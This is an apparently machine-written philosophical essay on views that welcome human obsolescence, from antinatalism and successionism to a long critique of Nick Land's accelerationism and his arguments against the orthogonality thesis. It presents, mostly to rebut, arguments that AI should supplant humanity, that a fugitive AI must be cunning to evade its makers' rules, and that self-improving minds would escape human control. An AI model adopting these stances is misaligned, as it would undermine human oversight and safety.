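# Philosophies that welcome human obsolescence, and the case against them

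## What does it mean to welcome human obsolescence?

Human obsolescence is the condition in which events in the world no longer depend on humans or lie under their control. It may end in extinction, or people could live on in the care of more capable beings, as dogs now live with humans. Most writers who have considered it treat it as a danger, but a scattered minority find it acceptable or even good. Some are pessimists who think life holds too much suffering to be worth continuing, and others are environmentalists who think the rest of nature would do better without people. Successionists, several of them prominent computer scientists, think artificial minds should take over from humanity or may rightly do so. Philosophers have taken stranger approaches. Nick Land sides with machine intelligence against its makers, Reza Negarestani argues that reason requires people to keep revising what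 "human" means, and Patricia MacCormack asks humans to stop reproducing for the sake of other life.

These writers mostly reject association with one another, and the charge that they welcome the end of humanity fits some much better than others. It helps to classify each writer by what they think will come after humanity, and then by whether they predict this outcome, accept it, desire it or see it as a duty.

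### What comes after humanity

In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres describes three of the six or more types of extinction covered in *Human Extinction*, Torres's history of the subject, published later that year. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out and never returns. Final extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out and leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens if humanity leaves successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

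Every final extinction is terminal, but a terminal extinction is final only if humans leave no successors. Suppose that parents edit their children's genes so heavily that a new species exists within two generations, and the remaining unmodified humans then die out. Or suppose that engineers build a population of intelligent machines while human numbers dwindle to nothing. In both cases, *Homo sapiens* dies out but leaves successors. This is full replacement, which is terminal extinction without final extinction. Humans might also hand over their place and survive, in which case they would be obsolete but not extinct.

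Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor. By that definition, a machine that killed everyone and then made paperclips forever would be humanity's successor, and its victory would be a replacement. Torres also classes this outcome as a normative extinction, and few people would welcome it. People who welcome replacement therefore need to specify which successors they would accept.

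The word "humanity" is also ambiguous. Torres (2025) collects some unusual definitions in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped to found the study of extinction risk, uses the word for Earth-originating intelligent life in general. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, biological or not. On either definition, the last member of our species could die without human extinction occurring. Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that two people may therefore both say they oppose human extinction while one wants to preserve the species and the other wants to phase it out.

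Torres goes further and classes leading transhumanists and longtermists as supporters of extinction, but on thinner evidence. Longtermists hold that the far future should weigh very heavily in what people do now. One of them, Toby Ord, writes that reaching our full potential would probably mean turning into something beyond the humanity of today. But a person can hope that her descendants will change without wanting unchanged humans to disappear. To connect the two, Torres predicts that posthumans would see little reason to keep an inferior species around, but concedes that both might coexist. Critics can fairly charge such views with indifference to the fate of the species, but wanting its end is a more serious charge that they have to prove for each writer.

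### Four attitudes

People can predict the end of humanity without welcoming it. The critic Adam Kirsch reports in The Atlantic's *The People Cheering for Humanity’s End* that Roger Hallam, a founder of the protest group Extinction Rebellion, speaks of extinction and genocide when he describes what climate change will bring. His group has blocked commuter trains to try to prevent this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, expects a superhuman AI built under anything like present conditions to kill everyone on Earth, and he wants developers to stop. By Torres's definitions, Yudkowsky is predicting replacement, because the AI would outlive humanity.

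Accepting humanity's end means seeing no reason to resist it. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in the 1960s that if people freely chose to have no children and the species died out as a result, nothing bad would have happened. He concluded that nobody has an obligation to keep humanity going. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber accepts that humans will be replaced. He says they will not remain the crown of creation in the long run and "that's okay", because there is grandeur in playing a small part in the universe's rise towards complexity. Torres's Truthdig essay *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* includes this remark and several like it.

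Some people go beyond accepting the end of humanity and want it to come. Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century German pessimist, thought the Earth would have been better as lifeless as the moon. In many passages he suggested that human extinction was desirable, though he never explicitly endorsed it or told people to stop having children. The roboticist Hans Moravec was more explicit. In a 1989 article he called himself an author who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century" and who suggests how to help the process along.

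Some philosophers go further and argue that people have a duty to act in ways that would lead to human extinction. David Benatar, the best-known living antinatalist, holds that bringing anyone into existence is a harm and that people ought not to do it. He foresees that extinction would result, and he welcomes it. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that if people can give future generations a much better world at a comparatively small sacrifice to themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do so. Since artificial creatures might have better lives than ours, he offered a "speculative argument" that humanity should engineer its own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them.

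| Attitude | Extinction without successors | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting it | Roger Hallam | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Accepting it | Jan Narveson | Jürgen Schmidhuber |
| Wanting it | Arthur Schopenhauer | Hans Moravec |
| Thinking it a duty | David Benatar | Derek Shiller |

Some of these placements are rough. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", could go in either the third or fourth row. Most of the quotations in the right-hand column come from Torres, who opposes the people quoted by name and chooses their starkest lines. Schmidhuber's remark is about humanity's rank more than its survival.

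Each step down the table also needs a new premise. The computer scientist Richard Sutton says that succession to AI is inevitable and that people should not resist it, but the second claim does not follow from the first. Similarly, an outcome may be better than the alternatives without anyone being obliged to bring it about, so Shiller has to add that we would sacrifice little.

People who want humanity to end also disagree about which means are acceptable. Benatar distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction" and permits only the second, through people declining to have children. Most of those who want extinction without successors agree with him, though the Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe environmentalist group, calls for mass murder. Torres finds no such restriction among those who are enthusiastic about humanity being replaced. On their view, if machines are the next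 step in cosmic evolution, human protest has no bearing on whether that step is good.

### Dying out and being gone

What a person can accept depends on which part of extinction they think is bad. Torres separates Going Extinct, the process in which the last people die, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Nearly everyone, including most of those who want humanity gone, agrees that a process full of suffering and early death would be terrible. They disagree about whether the state would be bad. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated this disagreement in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the wars differed more, because only total extinction rules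 out all the people who would have lived later. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that there would be 500 trillion of them if the species lasts another ten million years.

Torres draws the disagreement as a graph of badness against the number of deaths. The line rises with every death. For "equivalence" theorists, such as Narveson and Torres, it levels off once the last person has died, because nobody remains to suffer from humanity's absence. For "further-loss" theorists, such as Parfit, it rises sharply at that point. For those Torres calls pro-extinctionists, it falls, because they think the deaths are bad but the resulting absence of humans is an improvement.

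An equivalence theorist can therefore accept humanity ending because people choose not to have children, without wanting that to happen. A further-loss theorist cannot accept this, but may still accept replacement. If the loss consists of future happiness or unfinished science, successors who are happy, or who finish the science, would make up for it. So a person may dread extinction without successors more than anything else and still be willing to see *Homo sapiens* replaced.

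### Humanism and its critics

Humanism is the view that human beings and their capacities have a special worth that should guide ethics and politics. Humanists usually add that people share a universal nature that sets them apart from animals and machines. In *Critical Posthumanism, Now*, the cultural theorist Stefan Herbrechter attacks that separation, but he also thinks it would be short-sighted to abandon humanist achievements such as the careful reading of texts and the habit of criticism.

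Antihumanism is the rejection of "the human" as the source or measure of meaning and value. Its most famous image comes from the last sentence of *The Order of Things* (1966), where the French philosopher Michel Foucault imagined man vanishing "like a face drawn in the sand at the edge of the sea". Foucault was describing the end of a concept, not the extinction of the species. He held that people had not always understood themselves as "man". Eighteenth-century thinkers invented that figure, along with new ways of studying life, society and language, and later thinkers would replace it. He found this a profound relief, because people can remake what they have made. As Kirsch observes in The Atlantic, somebody has to be there to draw the next face, so human beings must survive for the concept to be replaced.

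Critical posthumanism is an academic movement that continues this line of criticism, though its name often misleads people. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter explains that the word can refer to thought about the "posthuman", a being that comes after us, or to thought that comes after *humanism*. He means the second. He criticizes the belief that humans differ in their very being from animals and technical objects, but he does not want to overcome or negate the human as such. In his view, a posthumanist can oppose human-centredness but is "certainly not antihuman". He wants people to act for as many of the planet's inhabitants as possible, which they could not do if they no longer existed.

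Herbrechter reads the movement's founders in a similar spirit. Rosi Braidotti's recurring motto is that we are all in this together. On his account, she holds that those whom humanists never counted as fully human may already be posthuman, in a political sense unrelated to machines. He says Katherine Hayles put the title of *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) in the past tense to show that the wish to leave the body behind was already present when cybernetics began. Neither point is a call for extinction. Herbrechter represents one strand of a divided field, and he admits that posthumanists disagree about whether the posthuman would be the best or the worst thing to happen to humanity. Still, the causes he reports from the field's leading figures, such as justice between species and solidarity with other embodied creatures, presuppose that humans are around to take them up.

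Transhumanism is the programme of using technology to improve human beings, possibly until they are no longer human. Transhumanists also speak of the posthuman, but as a future condition to aim for. Many of them hope to leave the living body behind, whereas critical posthumanists stress that people share it with other animals.

Inhumanism is a looser label for several views that humans have within them a force greater than themselves. Negarestani identifies this force with reason. In his view, people stay true to what is best in them by letting reason change their idea of what they are, wherever that leads, which is different from hoping that they die.

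### One revolt or two?

Kirsch argues that two of these tendencies have converged. In his book *The Revolt Against Humanity* and the Atlantic essay, he calls the first "Anthropocene anti-humanism", after the proposed geological age of human dominance. Ordinary environmentalists want to repair environmental damage for the sake of people as well as nature, while Anthropocene anti-humanists think that humanity will destroy itself and that people should welcome this as a just punishment. The second is transhumanism, whose supporters prize the science and technology that the anti-humanists blame. Kirsch writes that the two camps picture opposite futures, except that both are "worlds from which we have disappeared, and rightfully so". He thinks the revolt could matter even if all its forecasts fail, because it offers secular people an absolute moral cause and a reason for sacrifice.

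In Torres's terms, transhumanists and anti-humanists agree about terminal extinction but disagree about final extinction. Kirsch himself notes that transhumanists worry about humans disappearing too early, before anyone has invented our successors. Transhumanists also think a universe without minds would be meaningless, while anti-humanists think it would be perfectly fine.

In *The Revolt Against Humanity by Adam Kirsch*, the philosopher Ian James Kidd questions the environmental side of the thesis by asking whether the anti-humanists foresee the destruction of humanity or only of certain forms of human life, such as a consumer civilisation that runs on carbon. Someone who expects only certain forms to end may hope for a better civilisation afterwards, and does not belong in a revolt against the species.

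A harsher review, The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, complains that Kirsch describes the revolt but fails to answer it. The reviewer, who had noticed the same convergence in a 1994 book, finds the exposition clear and fair but reads the final chapter as a surrender. Kirsch holds that humanists honour freedom, reason and moral autonomy, and that they would betray all three by setting an arbitrary limit to progress. The reviewer thinks this begs the question, because it is far from obvious that people who would engineer humanity's disappearance stand for freedom, and because a strict scientific materialism casts doubt on both freedom and moral autonomy. The reviewer also rejects the defence that every species dies out eventually, since every person dies too and we do not treat that as a justification for suicide or homicide.

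Kidd makes no such complaint. He values Kirsch's sober pessimism and finds it hard to disagree with his doubts about the goodness of the species. But the reviewer in The New Atlantis has a point about the book's closing sentence, in which Kirsch hopes that "we" will not have the bad luck to belong to the last generation. That hope is about when extinction happens, and it doesn't answer the argument for extinction. The reviewer's reply draws on Hans Jonas, the German-born philosopher who thought people responsible for the continued existence of humankind. It will persuade those who already see Being Extinct as a loss, but an equivalence theorist would ask to whom the responsibility is owed.

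### What the dispute turns on

What it means to welcome human obsolescence depends largely on what people want to save. In *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman alive, able to feed themselves and have children but not to rebuild a population. She also imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason, so that people live on without complex language, art or science. The species survives in both cases, yet she suspects most of us would say humanity was over. If so, we value a set of abilities and achievements more than a kind of animal. But those abilities and achievements could in principle continue without any humans. Defenders of human beings have to explain why that would not be enough, and why their preference for humans is more than favouritism. Google co-founder Larry Page has accused one critic of "speciesism" for ranking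 silicon-based life below carbon-based life.

Those who would hand the world to machine successors also have questions to answer. If the machines had no experiences, many of their admirers would have to concede that the universe was as empty of value as if nothing had followed us, so it matters whether anyone could find out beforehand. They must also ask whether creating a better world for someone else would wrong the people who had to make way for it, and whether anyone could consent on behalf of everyone. Even if the succession were inevitable, that would settle neither question. Humanists, for their part, cannot simply appeal to human nature, since Foucault and his heirs dispute that a fixed human nature exists. This raises the question of whether anyone can defend human values without first claiming to know what a human being essentially is.

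## Why does Nick Land side with machine intelligence against humans?

Nick Land is a British philosopher who argues that capitalism is producing a machine intelligence that will leave nothing human behind, and that people have no good reason to resist it. In the 1990s he taught at the University of Warwick, where he and the cyberfeminist Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a collective interested in computers, fiction and the occult. Late in the decade he resigned and had a kind of breakdown. He later moved to Shanghai and returned to public view as a leading neoreactionary, one of a loose group of right-wing bloggers who reject democracy.

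Land's politics changed a great deal, but in *The no-human future* (2026), the philosopher Vincent Lê argues that the motive behind them was always to rid people of the belief that reality revolves around them. Around 1988, Land thought a revolution against capitalism would do this best. By 1993, he had begun to think capitalism itself would do it better, because the superintelligent machines it seemed likely to produce would show how limited and accidental human intelligence is.

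This explains why machines appeal to Land, but it doesn't justify taking their side. Copernicus argued that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, but that gave no one a reason to want it destroyed. People could likewise accept that human minds are nothing special and still want them to continue. Land's further reasons are a story about capital that he told in the 1990s and an argument about the goals of intelligent minds that he made on his blog in the 2010s.

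### Capital as a runaway process

Land's *Meltdown* (1994) begins in the Renaissance, when new habits of calculation and ocean navigation caused trade to grow rapidly. In his account, trade and technology then accelerated each other, eroded the social order and outpaced the governments that tried to control them. Eventually "markets learn to manufacture intelligence". Firms replace paid human work with machines, so capital keeps its human features only while it is underdeveloped. Land writes of capital that "Man is something for it to overcome: a problem, drag." He is adapting Nietzsche's prophet Zarathustra, who taught people that they should overcome man, but in Land's version capital does the overcoming.

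Land calls whatever holds this process back, including states, the Human Security System. He also accuses the left of defending the self, the family, the community and the nation against change. He expects artificial intelligence to emerge during this conflict, and he sympathizes with it as a fugitive. He predicts that its makers will own it as a slave and restrain it with rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and that police will already be waiting for it, so it will have to be cunning from the start.

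Much of Land's position comes from the French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) they described people, tools, money and institutions as parts that connect to form working "machines", with no human subject in charge. Capitalism, in their account, breaks down inherited codes such as kinship and rank and turns everything into flows of labour and money, though states and families keep trying to contain those flows. They asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or go further in its direction and "accelerate the process", a phrase they took from Nietzsche. They hedged their answer with "perhaps", but Land, who quotes the passage in "Meltdown", writes as if they had settled the matter.

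Land also changes the purpose of acceleration. In Verso Books' *On Nick Land*, McKenzie Wark describes his project as Deleuze and Guattari "without vitalism". They hoped to release the creative powers of life, but Land finds death, chaos and collapse. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on Land's concept of capital, also traces the idea of capital as an alien artificial intelligence back to Kant, who held that we know the world only as our own minds organise it. Land was looking for something to break in from outside that arrangement, and came to think capital was doing so.

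Land thinks commerce and technology amplify each other through positive feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change. Better machines bring in more money, which pays for better machines. In his view, the institutions of the Human Security System counteract this process through negative feedback, as a thermostat does when it switches off the heating in a room that gets too warm.

Land later called such a process "teleoplexy". Reza Negarestani explains the term in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (Triple Ampersand, December 2025), a long attack on Land. In a teleoplexic process, means become ends. People first build tools to make goods, but after enough rounds of competition, improving the tools becomes the goal, although nobody chose it. Land calls the result "indistinguishable from intelligence".

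Positive feedback alone does not make anything intelligent, since forest fires and bank runs have it too. Markets also have competition, which eliminates failures and so produces solutions that nobody planned. But these are solutions to problems set by whoever has money to spend, and so far those have been human beings. Land anticipates this reply, writing that investors benefit from the system only by conforming to its rule of maximising profit, so they serve it even while they grow rich. That is partly true, but an investor who would lose money by breaking this rule still has purposes of her own, and she can vote for a law that changes what is profitable.

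In "Meltdown", Land also dates the thresholds that the process passes as it speeds up: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half as long as the one before, falling from 256 years to one, so the series converges on 2012. Directly afterwards he writes, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." As a forecast, this failed. The *Editors' Introduction* to his collected writings, by Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier, describes the texts as "theory-fictions", which may excuse the dates. But if the dates are fiction, readers have no reason to treat the sentence that follows them as a prediction either.

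Other critics have complained that capitalism failed to do what Land expected. Alex Williams, who wanted to use acceleration for left-wing ends, argued in e-flux in 2013 that technological progress had become increasingly focused on supporting individual consumers, and that the source of innovation Land had identified was exhausted. That part of his complaint has dated badly. Lê mentions the Stargate Project, announced by Donald Trump, which aims to invest up to $500 billion in AI by 2029. Williams also argued that capital alone would not create a radically new society and that politics would have to. Stargate is weak evidence against this, since a president launched it.

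### The argument against orthogonality

On his blog, Land took up the orthogonality thesis, which researchers on AI risk often rely on. Bostrom (2012) named it in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might pursue nothing but paperclips. Bostrom also observed that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had called the "basic AI drives".

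Land uses the drives to attack the thesis. Put in order, his argument runs as follows:

1. Whatever else an advanced intelligence wants, it will try to preserve itself, acquire resources, work efficiently and find new methods, because these help with almost any goal.
2. These drives are the only real purposes. Every other final goal began as a means to something else and then outgrew its function.
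3. A mind that keeps improving itself will outcompete any mind that does not, including one that holds back for the sake of goals someone else gave it.
4. Human purposes will therefore not govern the most powerful minds.
5. Nor do they need to, because anyone who thinks the matter through will trust intelligence above their present values.

Hardly anyone in the debate disputes that the drives exist, but Land's opponents object to his claim that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes". The standard reply is that an instrumental drive has to serve some end. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips gathers energy in order to make them, and without that or some other goal it would have no reason to gather anything. On this view, the drives are universal because they are useful for so many different goals, and their universality is no evidence that those goals are unreal.

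Land defends his position with a claim about where goals come from: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." In *Of Machines and Monkeys*, the blogger Pollack quotes this line and finds it plausible. He writes that if nature is all there is, love, loyalty and justice are adaptations that helped our ancestors pass on their genes, although people now value them for their own sake.

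But this history supports Bostrom's view at least as well as Land's. If means regularly become ends, then evolution can produce many different ends, and it has. People adopt unrelated children, take vows of celibacy and devote their lives to chess. Each may have grown out of a drive that once helped our ancestors survive, but the origin of a goal does not determine whether someone really has it. A nun, for example, is not secretly trying to acquire resources.

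Pollack also objects to Land's claim that looking outside nature for "sovereign purposes" has no prospect of success, which he considers a statement of faith. Even if Land is right and nature contains no purpose with authority over us, Pollack argues that he is free to choose his own goals, such as loving his neighbour, and sees no reason to prefer the growth of intelligence. This seems correct, since the growth of intelligence would then have no more natural authority than human purposes.

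### Does thinking change what a mind wants?

Land's argument is stronger if its target is a claim about which minds to expect, since Bostrom's thesis is only about which minds are possible. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people worried about AI of defending the modest claim that a clever mind could have terrible goals, then reasoning as if intelligence and motivation had almost nothing to do with each other.

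The AI theorist Jessica Taylor, who credits Land with inspiring many of her thoughts on the subject, takes a middle position in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. She borrows two versions of orthogonality from Eliezer Yudkowsky. The weak version holds that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. The strong version adds that a strange goal makes such an agent no harder to build, apart from the difficulty of working out how to achieve it. Land never states his alternative precisely, so Taylor formulates it as the "diagonality thesis", that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks strong orthogonality and diagonality are both false.

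She argues against diagonality by pointing to the standard mathematical model of a rational agent, in which the agent assigns probabilities to states of the world and utilities to outcomes, then picks the action with the highest expected utility. The model requires an agent's preferences to be consistent but doesn't determine what they should be. Two perfectly rational agents can therefore go on forever wanting different things and disagreeing about propositions that nobody can test.

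The easiest to grasp of her arguments against strong orthogonality concerns the terms an agent uses to describe the world. A goal has to refer to things the agent believes in, but as the agent learns more, it may stop believing in them or find that they correspond to nothing definite. For example, people who study physics sometimes begin to doubt free will and no longer know how to apply values that depend on it. "Paperclip" is a useful concept for a creature about as intelligent as we are, but a much more intelligent one might find it an awkward way to classify matter. Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to translate old goals into a new picture of the world.

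Another argument is that beliefs and values are hard to tell apart. Suppose one farmer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a flood and values the crops that a wall would save at 100. A second farmer puts the chance at 20 per cent and values the crops at 50. Both expect a benefit of 10 from the wall (0.1 × 100 = 0.2 × 50), so both will build it if it costs less than that. Nobody watching them could tell which part of the decision came from belief and which from value. Nobody expects an agent's beliefs to stay the same as it becomes more intelligent, so Taylor doubts that its values are a separate component that stays fixed. She admits that this argument is weaker than some of her others, since a value might be fixed even if observers could not identify it.

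If she is right, intelligence changes what a mind wants without determining what it will finally want. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix human values in a machine and leave it to think. It is just as much a problem for Land, because a mind that has outgrown its original goals could adopt many others, and more intelligence for its own sake is only one of them.

### Would a self-improving mind win?

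Land's supporters say that competition determines the direction in which intelligence develops. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026), the fullest recent version of his argument, accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence guarantees neither kindness nor safety for humans. Its claim is about which minds will survive. A machine devoted to paperclips has to preserve its concept of a paperclip through every revolution in its understanding of physics and refuse any improvement to itself that would weaken that goal, while fighting off rivals that simply pursue more intelligence and more options. These disadvantages may be small, but in a ruthless enough race the rivals would win.

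The obvious objection is that the paperclip machine would also pursue intelligence, as a means to making paperclips. It could spend a billion years on science and expansion, then start making paperclips once it was safe. The author concedes that a mind can act curious and acquisitive without valuing curiosity or acquisition for their own sake. The argument therefore depends on the size of the handicap, which nobody has measured.

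Another objection, which the author calls "the real crux", is that a machine with a stupid goal, such as making paperclips, might gain a decisive lead early, disable every competitor and so escape selection altogether. The reply is that keeping such a lead would itself be hard, because the machine would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants. It would need to be extremely intelligent while still pursuing only paperclips, a combination Land says cannot last.

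It is also unclear whether selection favours intelligence. One reader of the essay noted that ants flourish because they are well adapted to their surroundings, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying programs might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The author replied that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. The essay also lists findings that would count against its argument, such as AI models keeping their original training targets while their understanding of the world changes.

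Land also argues from evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to spread their genes, but once they had large brains they invented contraception. In the post "Stupid Monsters" he concludes that nobody can enslave a thinking being to a command from outside. People who fear AI cite the same history, because it suggests that engineers will fail to make a superintelligence care about what they intended. Land agrees that control is difficult but dismisses their alarm as no argument against his thesis. He is right that a theory can be true even if it dooms us, but someone who accepts this one has an excellent reason not to build the machine.

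### Winning and being right

Negarestani, once widely read alongside Land and now among his fiercest critics, denies that self-improving minds ought to win even if they would. Land treats the result of a contest between intelligences as settling whose purposes deserve to prevail. Negarestani calls this a theft, because Land claims the authority of a justification without giving one. Prices, similarly, reflect scarcity, bargaining power and sometimes coercion, so a high price does not prove that anyone is right to pay it.

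Negarestani adds that a trait can be selected without being selected *for*, since survivors may share a trait that did not help them survive. If the firms that survive a recession all had clever software and cheap credit, their survival alone does not show which of the two saved them. Finding out would require knowing how a firm with only one of them would have fared. Land observes that intelligent systems have done well under capitalism and infers that capitalism selects for intelligence. Negarestani says that without a mechanism and a comparison, Land is only redescribing what happened as what had to happen.

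Lê has defended Land against this kind of criticism. According to Negarestani, Lê thinks philosophers who insist on giving and asking for reasons are dogmatic humanists, because they assume that human language and society set the standards for all thought. Negarestani reports that, for Lê, human reasons are idealisations that reality filters. Superior intelligences would do this filtering better than any debate could, and "only time will tell" which ideas survive.

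Lê is right that argument is not the final test of everything. Engineers can agree on a design for a bridge and still watch it fall down. But they learn from the collapse only because they had already decided that a bridge should stay up, and they then need to work out which assumption was wrong. As Negarestani says, signals mean nothing without norms about what counts as evidence or error. He also notes that "only time will tell" is itself a reason, offered to persuade people, so Lê cannot use it to show that reasons are obsolete.

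Land can still fall back on his prediction that the machines will win, which could be true even if he is wrong about justification. Negarestani's objections don't make human victory more likely, though he sometimes writes as if they did, for instance when he says that intelligence nobody can make intelligible "is not intelligence". He wants to preserve a link between intelligence and public reasoning, which is central to his own account of the inhuman. But a machine that nobody understood could take control of the world without being intelligent in his sense.

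### What people really want

If winning does not justify the machines, Land needs another reason to say that human purposes need not govern, and he looks for it in what people already want. In "Will-to-Think", another of his blog posts, he reworks a thought experiment about Gandhi. In the original, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to commit murder, because he doesn't want murders to happen. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land asks whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. He thinks any answer except no is self-defeating, because a person who refuses the pill has to use her intelligence to decide to distrust intelligence.

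Gandhi has more options than Land allows. He could look for a pill with milder side effects, or think for a few years about which changes to his values he would regard as improvements. He would be using his intelligence in both cases. The analogy also fails in the respect that matters most for human obsolescence, which is who becomes wiser. Gandhi would become wiser by taking the pill, and could then find out whether his old values were mistaken. If humanity builds a superintelligence that displaces it, the superintelligence becomes wiser and humans learn nothing. A person might trust her own improved judgment over her present values without agreeing to let someone else's judgment replace both.

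Land concludes that the way to get whatever we want is through "Pythia", his name for a self-improving AI, after the priestess of the Delphic oracle. He infers that "what we really want is Pythia". Negarestani calls this a non sequitur. Negarestani needs oxygen to write, but it does not follow that he really wants oxygen rather than writing. And if people depended on Pythia to achieve their goals, they would have good reason to look for a way around it or demand some control over it. This objection seems decisive because it relies only on the ordinary difference between a means and an end, and requires no view about the nature of reason.

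### Does Land recommend anything?

Land often presents himself as describing a process that will happen whatever anyone thinks. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), he warned readers to make up their minds quickly, because one of accelerationism's predictions is that they will be too slow to deal with it coherently. Accelerationism is the view that capitalist and technological processes should go faster. The critic Benjamin Noys coined the term in its current sense in 2010 for a tendency he opposed, and Land later adopted it.

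Land's writing is full of advice, so it is not pure description. "Meltdown" calls for tactics of "dismantling the past". His posts on intelligence describe even a confused struggle to become more intelligent as good in itself, and in "Will-to-Think" he tries to change the reader's mind. He both predicts humanity's end and wants it. The idea that this end is a duty has little place in his scheme, because he recognises no authority outside the process that could impose one.

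Land's forecast is in tension with his advice. If the process is unstoppable, his help is unnecessary, and if his help makes a difference, resistance might too. He could reply that his writing is part of the process, but efforts to regulate AI would then be part of it too.

Land is also vague about what will happen to humans. Lê describes his thought as an "ecstatic philosophy of human extinction", but "Meltdown" is full of people who merge with machines, alter their DNA and lose their identities in computer networks. "Nothing human" could mean that everyone dies, or that people change until nobody would recognise them as human. Artificial minds carry on in either case, so Land is predicting that humans will be replaced rather than die out without successors.

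### How much depends on his politics?

Much of Land's reputation now comes from the far right. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, a profile of him, describes how his long 2012 essay gave neoreaction a philosophical basis and the name "Dark Enlightenment". In that essay, he argues that modern democratic politics constantly transfers resources from productive people to unproductive ones and will eventually collapse as a result.

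The case against the orthogonality thesis does not include Land's politics, and neither does a defender's 2026 restatement of that case. People with very different commitments have also used his earlier work. In *Nick Land for A Queer Accelerationism!*, Rios (2025) reads it as the image of a queer future, although Land tends to disown those texts as belonging to "another life".

But Land's politics and his view of AI share the premise that competition settles questions better than discussion does. He would rather people left a failing institution for a rival than argued about how to reform it. Negarestani reports Land's remark that capitalism is operating when there is nothing to discuss. In a post called "Hell-Baked", Land accepts the label "Social Darwinist" and traces everything of value to the relentless culling of populations. The attitude predates his turn to the right, since "Meltdown"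 already describes politics as a kind of police work against the future.

AI systems will compete without limit only if people allow it. Governments could restrict which systems companies build, or rival companies could agree to stop. Land expects such efforts to fail because he thinks capital moves to wherever the rules are weakest. His forecast that human purposes will not govern depends on this premise more than his argument about goals does. The premise is a judgment about politics, so someone with more confidence in democratic institutions could accept most of what he says about intelligence and still reject the forecast.

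Land has attracted new readers in the past two years. Hurst (2026), in *Land Down Under*, describes a stream of people arriving at a Melbourne church for the launch of Lê's book *Unknown Lands*. d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, warns that ignoring Land is dangerous. Silicon Valley's "effective accelerationists" have adopted some of his vocabulary, but they promise that the machines will serve humanity. Lê thinks they have misunderstood him.

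Another explanation for the revival, from a column in Spike Art Magazine, is that Land was right. The columnist thinks technology and capital have already subjugated people, though in a duller way than Land imagined, through the erosion of human intellect and the lack of protection for workers. But legislatures can protect workers, so this version of the prophecy gives little support to the claim that nobody can stop the process.

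## Does a commitment to reason lead beyond the human?

Negarestani argued against Land that winning a contest gives nobody a reason to accept the result. But Negarestani also thinks that people who take reasons seriously will have to stop treating humanity as something that belongs to one species. He derives this from humanism itself, without any forecast about capitalism or superintelligence. Before him, the philosophers Jean-François Lyotard and Ray Brassier asked what becomes of thought, and of the meanings people live by, if the Earth is going to be destroyed.

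### The death of the sun

Lyotard (1991) sets out the problem in "Can Thought Go On without a Body?", an essay in *The Inhuman* written as a dialogue between a man and a woman, called He and She. The man tells an audience of philosophers that the sun will explode in 4.5 billion years. (Astronomers expect it to swell and then fade instead, but life on Earth will end either way.) When a person dies, others can remember her and make sense of the loss, and even after a nuclear war a survivor might write down what happened. After the sun's death, nobody will know it happened. The man calls this the "sole serious question to face humanity today", because wars, politics and philosophy will have been futile if thinking stops.

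He then treats it as an engineering problem. The body is the hardware that thought's software, language, needs to run, and human hardware depends on the sun. Engineers therefore have to build hardware at least as complex as a human brain but able to run on energy found elsewhere in the cosmos. He believes that research in fields from dietetics to nuclear physics already serves this purpose, whatever the researchers think they are doing.

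This gives people less reason to make way for machines than it may seem to. Nobody has to do anything about the sun for a very long time. The man also admits that engineers might learn to synthesise the body's nutrients away from the Earth, so living creatures, perhaps our own descendants, might survive. His argument also needs the premise that thought ought to continue. No fact about the sun can establish that premise, and an equivalence theorist such as Narveson would reject it.

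The woman accepts that the machines may be worth building but doubts that they would think. Someone who looks at a cup sees one side of it and expects the others, so there is always more to see. Thinking works in the same way, she says, and a machine that merely sorted data would be "a poor binarized ghost" of the thought it replaced. She adds that thinking involves suffering. Calligraphers and writers have to empty their minds of habits they enjoyed before the right stroke or phrase will come. She says that whatever leaves the Earth will need a body and wonders whether it will be able to suffer, but she never says that only humans can think.

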